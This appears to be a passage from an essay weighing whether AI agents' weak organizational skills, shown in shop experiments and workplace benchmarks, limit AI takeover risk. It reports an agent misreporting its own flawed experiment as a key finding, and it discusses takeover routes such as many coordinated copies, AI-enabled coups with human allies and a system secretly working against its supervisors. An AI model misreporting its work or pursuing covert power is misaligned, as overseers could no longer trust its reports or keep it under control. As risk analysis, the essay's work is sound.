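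Many copies of an AI might make up for the weaknesses of each one. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), estimated that the computing power needed to create the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argued that that many copies could be dangerous even if none were smarter than a person. Copies would also solve part of the loyalty problem, because they might share the same goals and wouldn't need wages.

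But if one AI organizes poorly, a group of its copies may too. The AI Village's agents were typically no more effective as a group than one agent alone, and the AI chief executive of Anthropic's office shop shared many of the AI shopkeeper's blind spots. If every copy is likely to miss the same mistake, adding more copies won't help much to catch it.

There is now a strong example of a large team of agents succeeding, though in mathematics. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The work took 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year, though an agent-hour isn't equivalent to a human hour. No group in the AI Village came close to achieving anything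 this difficult.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had help choosing the approach, the sort of decision that shop agents make badly. Carrying out the approach would still have been an extraordinary feat.

A team of 10,000 agents looking for a proof can also succeed when all but one of them fail, whereas one employee who signs a disastrous contract may bankrupt a company even if all the others serve customers well. The agents don't have to trust each other much either, since a proof checker can reject a false step no matter who wrote it. Agents carrying out a secret plan would have no such checker, and one careless copy could expose all the others.

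The most direct way for an AI to get around this problem is to work with human allies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials they relied on. Their main concern is a small group of people using AI, not an AI acting on its own. But an AI with its own goals could also benefit from human allies, who would already have bank accounts, legal rights and management experience.

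An agent with allies like these could be dangerous even if it were terrible at running a shop. But it would depend on them, at least at first, and they might disagree with it, betray it or want the power for themselves. To end up in charge, it would have to manage them for years. Trusting a false vote count and a forged set of minutes, as Claudius did, would be a serious weakness in that work, while ignorance of rotas and bread orders would matter little.

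Each of these routes makes organizational competence less necessary at the start but leaves some need for it later. The fact that AI agents run shops badly is therefore less reassuring, because a system that relied on its developer's organization or on human allies could do enormous harm before it had to run anything itself.

### Does success with checkable answers carry over?

It is clear when a proof or a break-in has worked, but this isn't true of most management. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas tasks in real workplaces are often connected to one another and depend on other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing. If models improve only at the kind of task found in benchmarks, 10,000 agents could solve a famous problem in a week even though none of them could run a café.

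Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

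While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku with its supplier in Vending-Bench, Astra didn't look for the fault in its own work.

The newest models haven't passed Epoch's test either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the next round met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The standard is strict, since people's first drafts often need revision too. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The models that fail the remaining tasks are therefore already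 doing some of Epoch's work.

Even enthusiastic assessments leave out much of what an organization needs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick notes that this definition excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, since computer use is only one part of them. Most of what Luna and Mona had difficulty with falls under those exclusions.

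Results from paid freelance work give more support to the idea that the skills carry over. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% by July 2026, with Fable 5. Stronger scaffolds accounted for some of the gain. Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's later gain on the index large and important, but notes that Opus 5.5 still beats it on two other tests in which a judge evaluates the finished work.

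Animations and floor plans are harder to check than proofs, so these gains suggest that progress isn't confined to mathematics and code. But a freelancer's job ends when the work is delivered, and it doesn't require remembering the brief six months later or noticing that the client should have commissioned something else.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a newer test that comes closer to ordinary office work. In it, 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days without constant direction, following rules and handling duties that changed. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other models completed fewer than 20%.

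If each day's result were independent, Fable 5.2's chance of completing five days in a row would be 0.696^5, or about 16%. Someone would therefore need to check its work several times a month. An office run by Fable 5.2 wouldn't necessarily collapse within a week, since a real company can usually survive a missed duty. But a system secretly working against its supervisors could hardly ask them to check its work.

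The ranking is also the reverse of the one in Vending-Bench, where Carbon finished well ahead of Fable 5.2. A model can apparently follow an organization's rules well but trade poorly. A single score therefore can't measure organizational competence, and a forecast of which model would lead would have depended on the benchmark used.

There is some reason to expect models to gain the harder skills too. They seem to be getting better at messy work, though they still do worse at it than at tidy work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original data, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembled real work. ORGWorld is a different test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model that completes 70% of its simulated workdays would have been hard to imagine when METR collected that data.

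How long the lag lasts may depend on how quickly models can learn from their results. Software can check whether the books balance, whether the shelves are full and how much money is left at the end of a simulated year, so developers can train models on these parts of management much as they train them on mathematics. Only people can show whether an employee will stay loyal or whether a neighbourhood wants another gift shop, and that takes longer. Luna's shop has produced one result in eight months, whereas a proof checker can evaluate thousands of attempts in a day.
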